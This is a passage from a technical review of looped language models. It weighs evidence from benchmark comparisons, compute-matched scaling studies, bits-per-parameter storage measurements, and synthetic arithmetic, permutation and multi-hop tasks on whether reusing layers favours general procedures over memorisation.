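Geiping and colleagues conclude that the loop helps most on harder tasks, such as ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, and that the two models are more alike on SciQ, which mostly requires recall. The GSM8K result fits this conclusion, since the looped model solved five times as many problems. The other results don't fit it, because the gain was 7.4 points on SciQ but only 2.2 on ARC-Challenge, and the largest gain in the table was on HellaSwag, where the finished model needed only eight passes to come near its best score. Guessing scores 25% on ARC-Challenge, so the looped model doubled its margin over chance, from 2.0 points to 4.2, but both models were so close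 to guessing that we can learn little about either from this test.

The comparison also can't separate a bias towards procedures from the benefit of extra compute. Each token passed through 132 layers in the looped model and eight in its parameter-matched twin, so the looped model used about sixteen times the compute. That much extra compute would be expected to bring a large improvement, and an ordinary model with the same compute might have improved as much or more. On GSM8K, both models also saw eight worked examples and wrote out their working, so the score doesn't measure hidden computation alone.

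Another test is to run the finished looped model with a single pass. It then solved no GSM8K problems and scored 47.1 on SciQ, down from 54.1 with one pass at 180 billion tokens. The team infers that everything the model learned later in training went into the loop. That seems right, though training rarely used so few passes. The result applies to facts as much as to reasoning. Between 180 and 800 billion tokens, the SciQ score with 32 passes rose by 13 points, so the model needed the loop to use what it had learned about science.

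The most suggestive result is that the model benefited from more passes when the prompt contained more worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 passes with no examples, about 20 with one example, and about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. This is hard to explain if the loop only retrieves stored answers.

### Giving the model the fact it needs

OpenBookQA is a set of science questions, each paired with a relevant fact that a tester can withhold (closed book) or include in the prompt (open book). If the looped model stores few facts but uses facts well, it should score much higher when the prompt includes the fact.

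It did improve, from 38.2% to 49.2%. OLMo-2, a much better trained ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, went from 46.2% to 53.4%. Geiping and colleagues say their model nearly closed the gap, and they take this to mean that it is capable but has memorised fewer facts.

But ordinary models show the same pattern. Of the nine the team tested, two gained more than the looped model's 11 points. Pythia-12B, an older ordinary model, gained 12.6 points, rising from 35.4% to 48.0%, and a version of OLMo-7B gained 11.6. Two others gained at least 9 points. OLMo-2 probably gained less because it had already learned more of the facts. A large improvement on this test shows that a model lacked facts and could use one when given it, and both can be true of models without loops.

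### How much of the gap does looping close?

Saunshi and colleagues trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. They compared each one with a model that had the same number of parameters and with the 24⊗1 model, which uses the same amount of compute and has a billion parameters.

They grouped 19 tests by what each seems to require. Closed-book questions ask for facts with no supporting text, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The maths problems are short word problems. The "reasoning primitives" are artificial exercises such as a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?, where the answer depends entirely on the prompt. They also measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

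| Model | Perplexity | Closed book | Open book | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24⊗1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12⊗1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12⊗2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, middle four looped | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| 4⊗1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4⊗6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24⊗1, layers pushed to be similar | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

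To summarise the results, the team defined a measure called "% Gap". It takes the difference between the parameter-matched and compute-matched models and asks how much of it the looped model recovers:

% Gap = (looped − parameter-matched) / (compute-matched − parameter-matched)

A value near 0% means that repeating layers did nothing to make up for the missing parameters, and 100% means that the looped model did as well as the full-size one. For 12⊗2, the value on closed-book questions is (9.3 − 8.2) / (11.2 − 8.2) = 1.1 / 3.0, or 37%. It is 56% on open-book questions and (51.2 − 35.7) / (47.5 − 35.7) = 15.5 / 11.8, or 131%, on the reasoning primitives, which is the order the hypothesis predicts.

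The figure for word problems is 282%, which is high because the denominator is small. The 12-layer and 24-layer ordinary models scored 26.7 and 29.3, only 2.6 points apart, so an improvement of 7.6 points gives a large percentage. Had the 24-layer model scored one point higher, the figure would have been about 210%. The improvement is about half the size of the one on the primitives. The other looped models did less well. The 6⊗4 model scored 29.8, about level with the 24-layer model, while 8⊗3 and 4⊗6 scored below it, at 28.4 and 24.8.

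The primitives provide the strongest support for the hypothesis. All four plain looped models beat the full-size model on them, and 4⊗6, which had the fewest parameters, scored highest. The answers can't have come from memory, because the prompt sets the values. But the procedure is simple, with at most one link to follow from one variable to another. For 4⊗6, the gap between recalling facts and reading also narrows, to 52% on closed-book questions against 61% on open-book ones.

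Saunshi and colleagues also compared models at equal perplexity, using checkpoints saved during training. The looped model did about as well as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on closed-book questions, and better on open-book questions and word problems. They call this an inductive bias towards reasoning. The result shows that looping changes more than how well a model predicts text overall. But the looped model also runs more steps for each token, and a deeper ordinary model might show some of the same advantage at equal perplexity.

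### Two results that complicate the hypothesis

One variant had twelve distinct layers, like 12⊗2, but ran the middle four layers four times and the others once, for an effective depth of 24. On closed-book questions it scored 11.0, recovering 94% of the gap, compared with 37% for 12⊗2. On word problems it recovered only 62%.

These two models had equal storage and compute. If a shortage of parameters determined how well a model learns facts relative to procedures, they should have had similar strengths and weaknesses. Moving the loop removed almost all of the loss on facts, but it also removed the advantage over the full-size model on word problems. The primitives score rose to 56.5, so the change didn't simply improve memory at the expense of reasoning.

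The other result comes from a model with no loop. Saunshi and colleagues trained an ordinary 24-layer model with an extra term in its training objective that rewarded similarity between successive blocks of four layers. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two blocks' parameter vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. By the end of training, the cosine was about 0.98 or higher. The blocks can still differ at 0.98, where the part of one vector that doesn't line up with the other is about a fifth of its length.

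This model matched the ordinary one on perplexity and scored higher on everything else. Its score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 on word problems and from 47.5 to 57.2 on the primitives, but only from 11.2 to 12.5 on closed-book questions. A weaker push towards similarity lowered the primitives score to 42.5, so differences of a few points on those exercises deserve some caution. Even so, the model improved on reasoning without getting worse at recalling facts, and it had all of its billion parameters available for storage. This supports the premise that reusing an operation favours general procedures, and counts against the idea that a model must be short of space to learn them.

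### Ouro and the problem of different data

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Ouro models on 7.7 trillion tokens, the largest training run. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and Ouro-2.6B has 48, and both run all their layers four times. The team started with eight passes but cut them to four when training became unstable. A small extra component, the exit gate, learns when further passes would no longer improve the prediction.

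Zhu and colleagues compared the Ouro models with several families of ordinary models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, and reported that they match models two to three times their size. In the table, BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning puzzles, MATH500 contains competition-style maths problems and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Ouro-1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro-2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
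| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

These results only partly match what the hypothesis predicts. As it predicts, the looped models trail on MMLU, which draws on broad knowledge, and lead by more than 20 points on competition maths. But they don't lead on programming, which also takes many steps, and only the smaller one leads on GSM8K.

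The comparison is not matched in compute either. The looped model in each pair uses more compute per token. With four passes, Ouro-1.4B uses about as much as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters, and Ouro-2.6B about as much as one with 10 billion. However, Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so Ouro-1.4B used less than half the total training compute of Qwen3-4B, estimated by multiplying parameters by passes and tokens. That is an impressive result, but it doesn't show how much of the performance is due to the loop.

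The two families learned from different text. Ouro's later training used a larger share of mathematics and code, and its last stage included 90 billion tokens of questions with answers, some with the reasoning written out, which are not standard data. The team removed material that overlapped with well-known tests, but training on similar problems can still raise scores.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, measured how much such data can do. For the last 15% of training, they raised the share of mathematical text to 20% and drew it from a better source. The score of an ordinary 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters on word problems rose from 13.6 to 33.0. A looped model trained on the same mixture rose from 6.9 to 27.0. The change of data added about 20 points to each score, while the ordinary model led the looped one by about 6 points. When models have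 different training data, a lead on maths tests is therefore weak evidence about looping. To isolate the effect of the loop, Zhu and colleagues ran controlled experiments on synthetic tasks.

### What a repeated pass is worth

Studies from 2026 compared looped and ordinary models more systematically, mostly by their loss, the error in next-token prediction. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with the same effective depth of 20 layers. Two layers at each end ran once. The 16 in between were either all distinct or a smaller block that ran two, four or eight times. The team then fitted a formula for a model's effective number of parameters:

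N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

Here N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec is the number inside the loop, and r is the number of passes. If φ were 1, four passes through a block would reduce the loss as much as four separate blocks, and if φ were 0, the extra passes would not reduce it at all. The best fit was φ = 0.46, so four passes reduce the loss as much as 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks.

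For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters, about half of them inside a loop that runs four times, predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters. But it takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The loop makes the stored parameters more useful, but a model with separate layers would perform better for the same compute. A later run with about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the main set showed a similar gap.

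Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tuned each design separately and found a smaller penalty for sharing layers. With two passes, a model with shared layers needed 6 to 8% more compute than one with separate layers to reach the same loss. When every token was new, the best number of passes lay between one and two at every budget they tried.

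They also found that part of the apparent benefit of looping comes from rescaling the model's state between passes and adding the original input back in, which looped models usually do. When they added these operations to a model without a loop, it matched a standard model's loss with 1.25 times less compute at their largest budget. The two-pass looped model, which used the same operations, needed about 1.26 times less.

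Looping looks better when a developer wants to save parameters. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Its looped design scored about 3 points higher than an ordinary model of equal size on a broad set of tests, but the ordinary model used less compute, as did the twin of the 3.5-billion-parameter model.

If the number of parameters is fixed, developers can use extra compute for more passes or more text. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) estimates that, for large compute budgets, developers with ten times the compute should use about 1.7 times as many passes and 5.8 times as many tokens. Prairie and colleagues had found that passes should increase more, by a factor of about 2.5. On either estimate, most of the extra compute should go into more text.

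Some of the shortfall may come from immature methods. Prairie and colleagues traced the instability of earlier looped models to the step that carries the old state into the next pass. If that step enlarges part of the state by 10% each time, that part grows about 21-fold over 32 passes. Constraining the step so that it always shrinks the state fixed the instability. Schwethelm and colleagues raised φ to 0.65 by giving information a second route between passes. Correcting only the later half of the passes, a shortcut similar to the one used for the 3.5-billion-parameter model, lowered φ to 0.38.

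### Repeated text changes the answer

Chen and colleagues' results reversed when text was scarce. They trained models ten times over on the same 100 million tokens. As they increased the compute, the best number of passes rose from about one to about seven. Adding passes took 2.2 times less compute to match the best result from enlarging an ordinary model.

Their explanation is that overfitting (learning the training text too specifically to predict new text well) depends on the number of parameters a model stores rather than the number of layers it runs. Larger models needed a stronger penalty on the size of their parameters to prevent overfitting, while adding passes hardly changed the penalty needed.

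This is the clearest evidence that limited storage can discourage memorisation, but it comes from models that could feasibly memorise their training text. They had between 120 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 2.4 to 28 bits for every distinct training token, compared with about 0.0004 for Ouro-1.4B. This effect of looping should matter much less in models with so little storage per token. The experiment also measured prediction of new text, which can improve without general procedures.

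### Does the advantage on reasoning survive matched compute?

Looped models may still reason better even if they predict text worse at matched compute, because Saunshi and colleagues found better reasoning despite worse perplexity. Kapl and colleagues repeated much of that comparison with larger models and more text. They trained the models with 1.7 billion parameters at full size on about 400 billion tokens.

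| Model | Closed book | Open book | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24⊗1 | 18.6 | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| 12⊗1 | 17.3 | 25.3 | 5.4 | 35.4 |
| 12⊗2 | 15.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 | 41.2 |
| 12 layers, middle four looped | 17.0 | 27.3 | 6.9 | 39.9 |
| 4⊗6 | 15.1 | 23.7 | 3.4 | 33.8 |
| 24 layers, grown by copying | 19.1 | 29.8 | 18.2 | 48.0 |

The advantage on the primitives persisted in the two looped models with twelve distinct layers, but 4⊗6, the best plain loop in the earlier study, did no better than the full-size model. In a smaller family, only the looped model that kept half of the layers beat the full-size model, by just over a point. The advantage on word problems disappeared. The % Gap for 12⊗2 was 282% in the earlier study but would be −26% here, because the looped model did worse than the 12-layer model that ran once. Kapl and colleagues used training settings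 chosen for ordinary models and note that others might suit loops better, which could explain some of the difference.

Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on word problems or reasoning primitives, and they consider the link between looping and reasoning unresolved. But most of their models were small. The most compute they used for any model in their main set was about 1/70 of what Saunshi and colleagues would have used for each 24-layer model, so a real difference might not have appeared.

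At matched compute, looped models predict unseen text worse than non-looped models and usually recall fewer facts. They are often better at tracking variables within a prompt, but not reliably better at maths problems. This advantage is much narrower than a general tendency to learn meta-strategies and logic.

The last row of the table comes from a different training method, which starts with a shallow model and repeatedly copies layers from its middle, then lets the copies change independently. The finished model has 24 distinct layers and no loop. It took about 80% of the usual training compute, yet it did best on word problems and primitives and did no worse on facts. This result and the earlier model whose layers only resembled each other suggest that the benefit comes from repeated structure, which a model can have while keeping its full storage.

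### Giving looped models more storage

Two teams tried to make up for a loop's lack of storage directly. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer models with about 200 million parameters, in which each layer could repeat itself up to three times, and compared them with an ordinary 36-layer model. The looped model did better on maths at matched compute, needing 1.69 bits per byte to encode the reference text against 1.80 for the 36-layer model (fewer is better). It did worse on questions about everyday knowledge, with 50.1% correct against 52.3%.

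The team then added memory banks, which are tables of trained entries that each layer can read from. The best version needed 1.62 bits per byte on maths and answered 51.1% of the everyday questions correctly. An enlarged 36-layer model still did better on the everyday questions, at 53.5%. These results fit the idea that loops help with reasoning while parameters store facts. However, the models were small, and a model that assigns a higher probability to a solution may still fail to solve the problem itself.

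In *Depth-Recurrent Attention Mixture (Dreamer)*, Knupp, Metzen and colleagues (2026) removed the shortage of parameters. Their model, Dreamer, loops a single layer that contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each pass. It can therefore store as much as an ordinary model that uses the same compute. They matched the two models in parameters, compute and memory.

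At an effective depth of 32, Dreamer averaged 51.4% on four sets of maths questions, against 39.5% for the ordinary model. Both were trained on about 100 billion tokens of instruction data with short explanations, which is not standard training data. When new versions of both models were trained on more varied text, Dreamer had a smaller lead on tests of general knowledge and language, averaging 37.4% against 34.5%. Its largest gain on these tests was in factual recall, where it scored 7.0% on TriviaQA against 1.6%.

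Much of Dreamer's advantage depends on how it chooses experts. In a version with an effective depth of 16, replacing its new selection method with a conventional one cut its average maths score from 45.7% to 33.2%, barely above the ordinary model's 32.3%. Looping alone therefore contributed little, and the gain came from combining it with a better way of finding stored material. Dreamer had as many parameters as the model it beat, so a difference in storage space can't explain the gain.

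## Do looped models store less, or use what they store better?

Scores on ordinary text can't show whether a looped model remembers less or reasons better, because nobody knows exactly what the training text contained. The answer to a closed-book question may have appeared there a thousand times or not at all. Several teams have therefore trained small models from scratch on invented material. They know every fact and rule the model could have memorised, so they can separately measure how much it stores and how well it combines what it has stored.

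### Measuring storage with invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage using short biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random and put them into ordinary English sentences. No rule predicts random choices, so a model can reliably get them right only by storing them. A fixed set of real facts wouldn't work as well, because a designer could in principle build those facts into the model's architecture without adding to its parameter count.

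The number of possible biographies determines how much information each one contains. There are 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, so each person's attributes contain about 47.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the product of these numbers. The model must also learn the names, which add about 10.6 bits each when 100,000 names are drawn from 160 million possibilities. The whole set therefore contains about 5.8 million bits.

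To find out how much of this a model has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li look at the probabilities it assigns to the names and attributes, and ignore the rest of each sentence. For N people and a model with P parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is:

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here N₀ is the number of possible names and S₀ the number of possible sets of attributes. The model's average loss is p₁ on a name and p₂ on a person's attributes. If the model knows every attribute, p₂ is 0 and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. If it can only guess, e^p₂ equals S₀ and the attributes contribute nothing. Partial knowledge also counts, so a model that knows only the year of someone's birth gets 7.6 of the 16 bits for the date.

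When training presented each fact 1,000 times, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter at their best. Depth and width made little difference. With only 100 presentations, the best figure fell to about 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training tokens were also junk, models stored about a twentieth as much of the useful material as they did at 100 presentations without junk. Many facts in standard data are rare and surrounded by irrelevant text, so an ordinary chatbot probably stores less than 2 bits of facts per parameter.

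### Looping doesn't change how much a parameter stores

Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, repeated this experiment with looped models. They trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, again with 1,000 presentations. Models that ran their layers once and models that ran them four times both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, found the same for one, four and eight passes through the layers.

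Looped models should therefore store as much as a parameter-matched model but less than a compute-matched one, which fits their weaker results on closed-book questions after training on ordinary text. So looping doesn't by itself stop a model from memorising. However, the biographies contain no rule to discover, so they measure how much a model can memorise, not whether it would memorise if it could learn a procedure instead.

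### Why another estimate is 3.6 bits

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much can language models memorize?*, estimate that similar models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They divide what a model has learned into generalisation, which is information about the process that produced the data, and unintended memorisation, which is information about the particular dataset. To measure total capacity, they trained models on random data, which rules out generalisation, so everything the models learned counted as memorisation.

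This measure is broader than Allen-Zhu and Li's, which counts only names and attributes even though the models also use parameters to learn the surrounding sentences. The training set-up also affects the result. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, though it reports its figures as amounts the models achieved, not necessarily the most they could store. Neither 2 nor 3.6 bits per parameter is a fixed property of language models, but the comparison between looped and ordinary models is sound because both teams measured the two kinds of model in the same way.

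The estimate of how many bits a model stores per parameter can affect whether a table would fit in it. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the table for adding three three-digit numbers would need 3.3 billion parameters instead of 6 billion, so it would just fit in the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model.

Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until their capacity is full, after which unintended memorisation declines and they begin to generalise. This supports the idea that a shortage of storage pushes models towards general solutions. However, a looped model should run out of storage no sooner than an unlooped model with the same number of parameters.

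### Recall can need several passes too

Massoli and colleagues also measured when stored facts become available during the loop. After each pass, they used a small decoder to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state. They trained the decoder on some of the people the model had learned about and tested it on others, so the decoder could not have memorised the answers. The table gives the number of passes before the decoder could recover 95% of the information available after the final pass, with fractions of a pass estimated.

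| People memorised | Model with 4 passes | Model with 8 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 50,000 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.8 | 6.7 |

The more facts a model had stored, the more passes it took to retrieve one. So when accuracy rises with the number of passes, the model may only be recalling facts. But when training corrected the prediction after every pass, with a separate output adjustment for each pass, almost all the information was available after one pass.

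This affects how to interpret a result from Zhu and colleagues, who compared an Ouro model's scores on the MMLU exam after one pass and after four. The scores rose by 156% in elementary mathematics and 143% in formal logic, but by only 14% in virology and 8% in global facts. Zhu and colleagues took this as evidence that loops help models manipulate knowledge.

But percentage increases look large when the starting score is low, and after one pass the model was no better than guessing at formal logic. Its formal logic score rose by 34 percentage points, from 24% to 58%. High-school psychology rose by 42 points, government and politics by 40, and high-school physics by 22. So subjects that seem to depend mainly on learned facts can gain more than subjects that need calculation. The synthetic tasks separate the two more clearly.

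### Arithmetic trees

To test whether models can combine stored rules, Zhu and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 23, with each operation written before the two expressions it applies to. For example, + × 5 6 − 3 9 means (5 × 6) + (3 − 9). The product is 30, which equals 7 modulo 23, and the difference is −6, which equals 17. Adding 7 and 17 gives 24, so the answer is 1. The model must answer without writing any working.

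A model can store the results of single operations, since addition, subtraction and multiplication each need a table of only 529 cells. But no model could store the answers to all expressions with 24 operations, because each expression contains 25 numbers, and there are about 10³⁴ ways to choose them even if the operations and their arrangement stay the same. The model therefore also needs a procedure for working through an expression in the right order.

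For each maximum length, the team trained models on expressions of every length up to the maximum and tested them at the maximum. Random guessing would get about 4% right.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12⊗1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2⊗1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2⊗6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3⊗1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3⊗4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6⊗1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
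| 6⊗2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

At 24 operations, the 3⊗4 model scored 92.2%, compared with 11.0% for the parameter-matched model and 34.8% for the compute-matched 12-layer model. The 12-layer model could in principle have learned three layers and repeated them four times, so its low score must be due to training. An inductive bias towards procedures would produce this kind of difference.

The advantage wasn't uniform, as the 6⊗2 model did no better than the 12-layer model at 24 operations and worse at 16. The 12-layer model scored 94.4% at 16 operations, so it could generally handle such expressions, and more training might have been enough for the longer ones. The team reported the best of three runs for each model, so the results don't show how reliably each design succeeds.

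### Questions that chain several facts

The same team tested models on chains of invented facts, using questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Bob?" The 500 people were split into five groups of 100, and 20 kinds of relation linked each person to people in the next group. The test questions had three links, and the team counted 100 × 20³, or 800,000, of them. They trained models on between 2.5% and 25% of these questions and tested them on 3,000 others.

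Models with more passes needed fewer training questions. With 120,000 questions, 6⊗4 learned faster than 6⊗2, which learned faster than 6⊗1. All three had the same number of parameters, so the comparison shows that extra steps help, but it doesn't separate their benefit from that of reuse.

A shortage of storage can't explain the result. Each answer is one of 100 people and takes about 6.6 bits to store, so a table of all 800,000 answers would take about 5.3 million bits. Six layers of the width the team used have roughly 75 million parameters, enough to store 150 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. Every model had room to store the whole table nearly thirty times, yet the looped models learned to answer questions that weren't in the training data.

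The compute-matched comparison is weaker evidence. The 6⊗4 model did better than a 24⊗1 model, but with 120,000 training questions the 24-layer model did not do much better than the six-layer one. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this was due to chance or insufficient tuning and say the comparison needs further experiments. They conjecture that sharing layers reduces the number of possible solutions, so training needs fewer examples to find one that repeats the same operation. This is close to the premise that reuse favours general procedures, but a comparison with a model that may have been poorly tuned gives that premise little support.

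### Tasks on which separate layers do just as well

On the addition and word problems from Saunshi and colleagues, discussed earlier, models benefit greatly from extra steps but hardly at all from sharing layers. The same is true of the team's third task, which involves following hops through a string of letters.

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Ordinary, compute-matched | Guessing |
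|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 passes) | 100.0 | near 0 |
| Following 32 hops | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 passes) | 99.6 | 25 |
| Word problems | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 passes) | 73.2 | 14 |

In the hopping task, called p-hop, the model starts from the last letter of a string. It finds the previous occurrence of that letter, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats from there. In C D B C A B D A, the last letter is A. The previous A is followed by B, the B before that is followed by C, and the C before that is followed by D, so the answer after three hops is D. The test strings had 256 letters, and a layer with six passes had to follow 32 hops, or more than five per pass on average.

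On the word problems, a one-layer model's score rose from 24.5% with one pass to 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight. Looping a four-layer model twice raised its score only from 71.3% to 71.6%. More passes hardly helped once a model had enough steps for these problems.

The number of steps therefore explains most of the variation in these results. The arithmetic trees may differ because a solution for such long expressions is harder to find in training, even when the model has enough layers.

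### A permutation task and the learning rate

*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, October 2026) examines that possibility more closely. Each prompt gave a model the links of a circular route through 16 points, in shuffled order, and the model had to report which point it would reach after a given number of hops from a starting point. The route was chosen at random from about 1.3 trillion, so the model could not rely on stored answers. A run counted as successful if the model got at least 80% of answers right at every distance from 1 to 15 hops.

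With the team's initial settings, a 4⊗8 model succeeded in all five runs and an ordinary 32-layer model in none, although the ordinary model had 25.7 million parameters and the looped model had 3.2 million. The ordinary model's training loss barely changed over the last 70,000 of its 100,000 training steps, so it wasn't just slow to learn. A 16⊗2 model, which loops only twice, also failed in every run.

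However, those settings included a learning rate of 0.001, which had been chosen for the looped model. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The results changed when the team lowered it.

| Learning rate | 4⊗8, successful runs | 32⊗1, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.0003, the difference was one run out of five, which could easily be chance. So the learning rate explains most of the ordinary model's failure. The looped model still worked across a wider range of rates, and at 0.0003 it reached a solution after 45,000 steps on average, compared with 55,000 for the ordinary model. This practical advantage is much smaller than the first comparison suggested.

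The ordinary model also did better when the team trained it to predict the next token from layers 8, 16 and 24 as well as from the last layer. It then succeeded in two of five runs at the original rate. Only the looped models started training with part of each layer set to zero, which can make training steadier, so sharing layers may not explain the whole difference.

The team also tried a harder version with 32 points on the circle instead of 16. On a circle of 16 points, 15 hops forward is the same as one hop back, so no question needs more than eight hops. With 32 points, every distance up to 15 needs the full number of hops. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the ordinary model never got beyond one hop in any of three runs. The looped model reached six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in the third, so its lead depends on a single run.

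The learning rate is less likely to explain the arithmetic-tree result, because Zhu and colleagues tried four rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005. They used only 0.0005 for the multi-hop questions, so the 24-layer model might have done better at a lower rate. The arithmetic-tree result is therefore the strongest evidence here that sharing layers helps training find a procedure, beyond the benefit of having more steps.

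### Problems like those in training

Nearly all of these tests used problems of the same kind and length as the training problems. The addition task was an exception, because Saunshi and colleagues trained the models on lists of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 numbers but also tested them on lists of 24. The single layer with 12 passes got 99.9% of these right, and the ordinary 12-layer model got 100%. This is a mild test, since 24 falls between two training lengths. A model that handles 24 operations in an arithmetic tree may still fail at 25. Each model also practised only one kind of task, so its success can show that it learned a procedure for that task, but not that it learned a meta-strategy.

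The multi-hop test questions were new, but the model had probably seen their parts in training. With 100 people and 20 relations, there are 2,000 possible links at each position in the chain. A training set of 120,000 questions therefore uses each link about 60 times, on average, in the same position as in the test. A harder test would ask the model to use a link in a position where that link had never appeared in training.

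## Can looped models handle new combinations and longer problems?

A model can do well on new problems that resemble its training problems by using rules that work only for familiar facts or lengths. Two harder tests can expose such rules. One tests systematic generalisation, which means combining facts the model learned separately and never combined in training. The other tests depth extrapolation, which means solving problems that need more steps than any training problem. Stored answers don't help with either test. A model that has learned a separate routine for each length should also fail on problems one step longer than those in training, while a model that repeats the same step only has to repeat it once more.

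### A two-hop question with a withheld combination

Suppose a model learns six facts about invented people:

- Ada's teacher is Ben.
- Dan's teacher is Ben.
- Ben's doctor is Cleo.
- Ben's neighbour is Hana.
- Eva's teacher is Finn.
- Finn's doctor is Gus.

Training also includes two-hop questions, which join two facts, but none of them uses either fact about Finn.

| Question | Answer | Use |
|---|---|---|
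| Who is Ada's teacher's doctor? | Cleo | Training |
| Who is Dan's teacher's neighbour? | Hana | Training |
| Who is Dan's teacher's doctor? | Cleo | Test, with facts that appear in other training questions |
| Who is Eva's teacher's doctor? | Gus | Test, with facts that appear in no training question |

The question about Dan is new, but the model has already used both facts it needs in the same positions in other questions. The multi-hop test by Zhu and colleagues in the previous section consisted mostly of questions of this type. The question about Eva is harder because the model has never used either fact in a chain. To answer it, the model has to treat Finn as it treats Ben.

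### Ordinary models fail where looped models succeed

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) built a large version of this test in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. They invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with about 20 facts per entity, or 40,000 in total. The models trained on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts. One test contained 3,000 new pairings of facts from that 95%, and another contained nearly 2,000 pairings of facts from the remaining 5%.

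Each model had a four-layer block that ran one, two, four or eight times. The one-pass model, which is an ordinary model, failed completely on the reserved facts, while the looped models learned to combine them. Accuracy levelled off after about 7,000 epochs (complete runs through the training data) with two passes, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer model, which uses as much compute as the two-pass model, stayed at zero accuracy however long it trained.

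The likely reason is where each model stores its facts. An ordinary model finds Eva's teacher in its early layers and has to find Finn's doctor in later ones. But it can answer the simple question "Who is Finn's doctor?" using only early layers, so training doesn't push it to store that fact in later layers too. A looped model runs the same layers again, so the fact is still available on the next pass. Kohli and colleagues' measurements of internal states support this account. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports a matching pattern in ordinary models, which eventually learned to use a reserved fact for the first hop but consistently failed when the second hop required one.

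This is better evidence for the premise about reuse than the comparisons in earlier sections, because the looped model beat an ordinary model that used the same compute and had twice as many layers to store things in. A lack of storage space can't explain the result. Each answer takes about 11 bits, so all the facts and training questions take about 3.4 million bits. The looped block has about 28 million parameters, which can store about 56 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

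Kohli and colleagues used a single learning rate throughout, which might have put the ordinary models at a disadvantage, as it did in the permutation task. But the eight-layer model did learn to answer new questions about familiar facts, so its training hadn't simply failed. The experiment also used small models, one type of problem and a separate token for every entity and relation. The result may not hold for ordinary text, which is much messier.

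### Memorisation first, generalisation much later

The four-pass model learned in three stages. At around 100 epochs, it had memorised the training questions but still failed on new ones. After much more training, it began to answer new questions about familiar facts. It started to combine the reserved facts only once it was almost perfect on those questions, thousands of epochs after memorising the training set.

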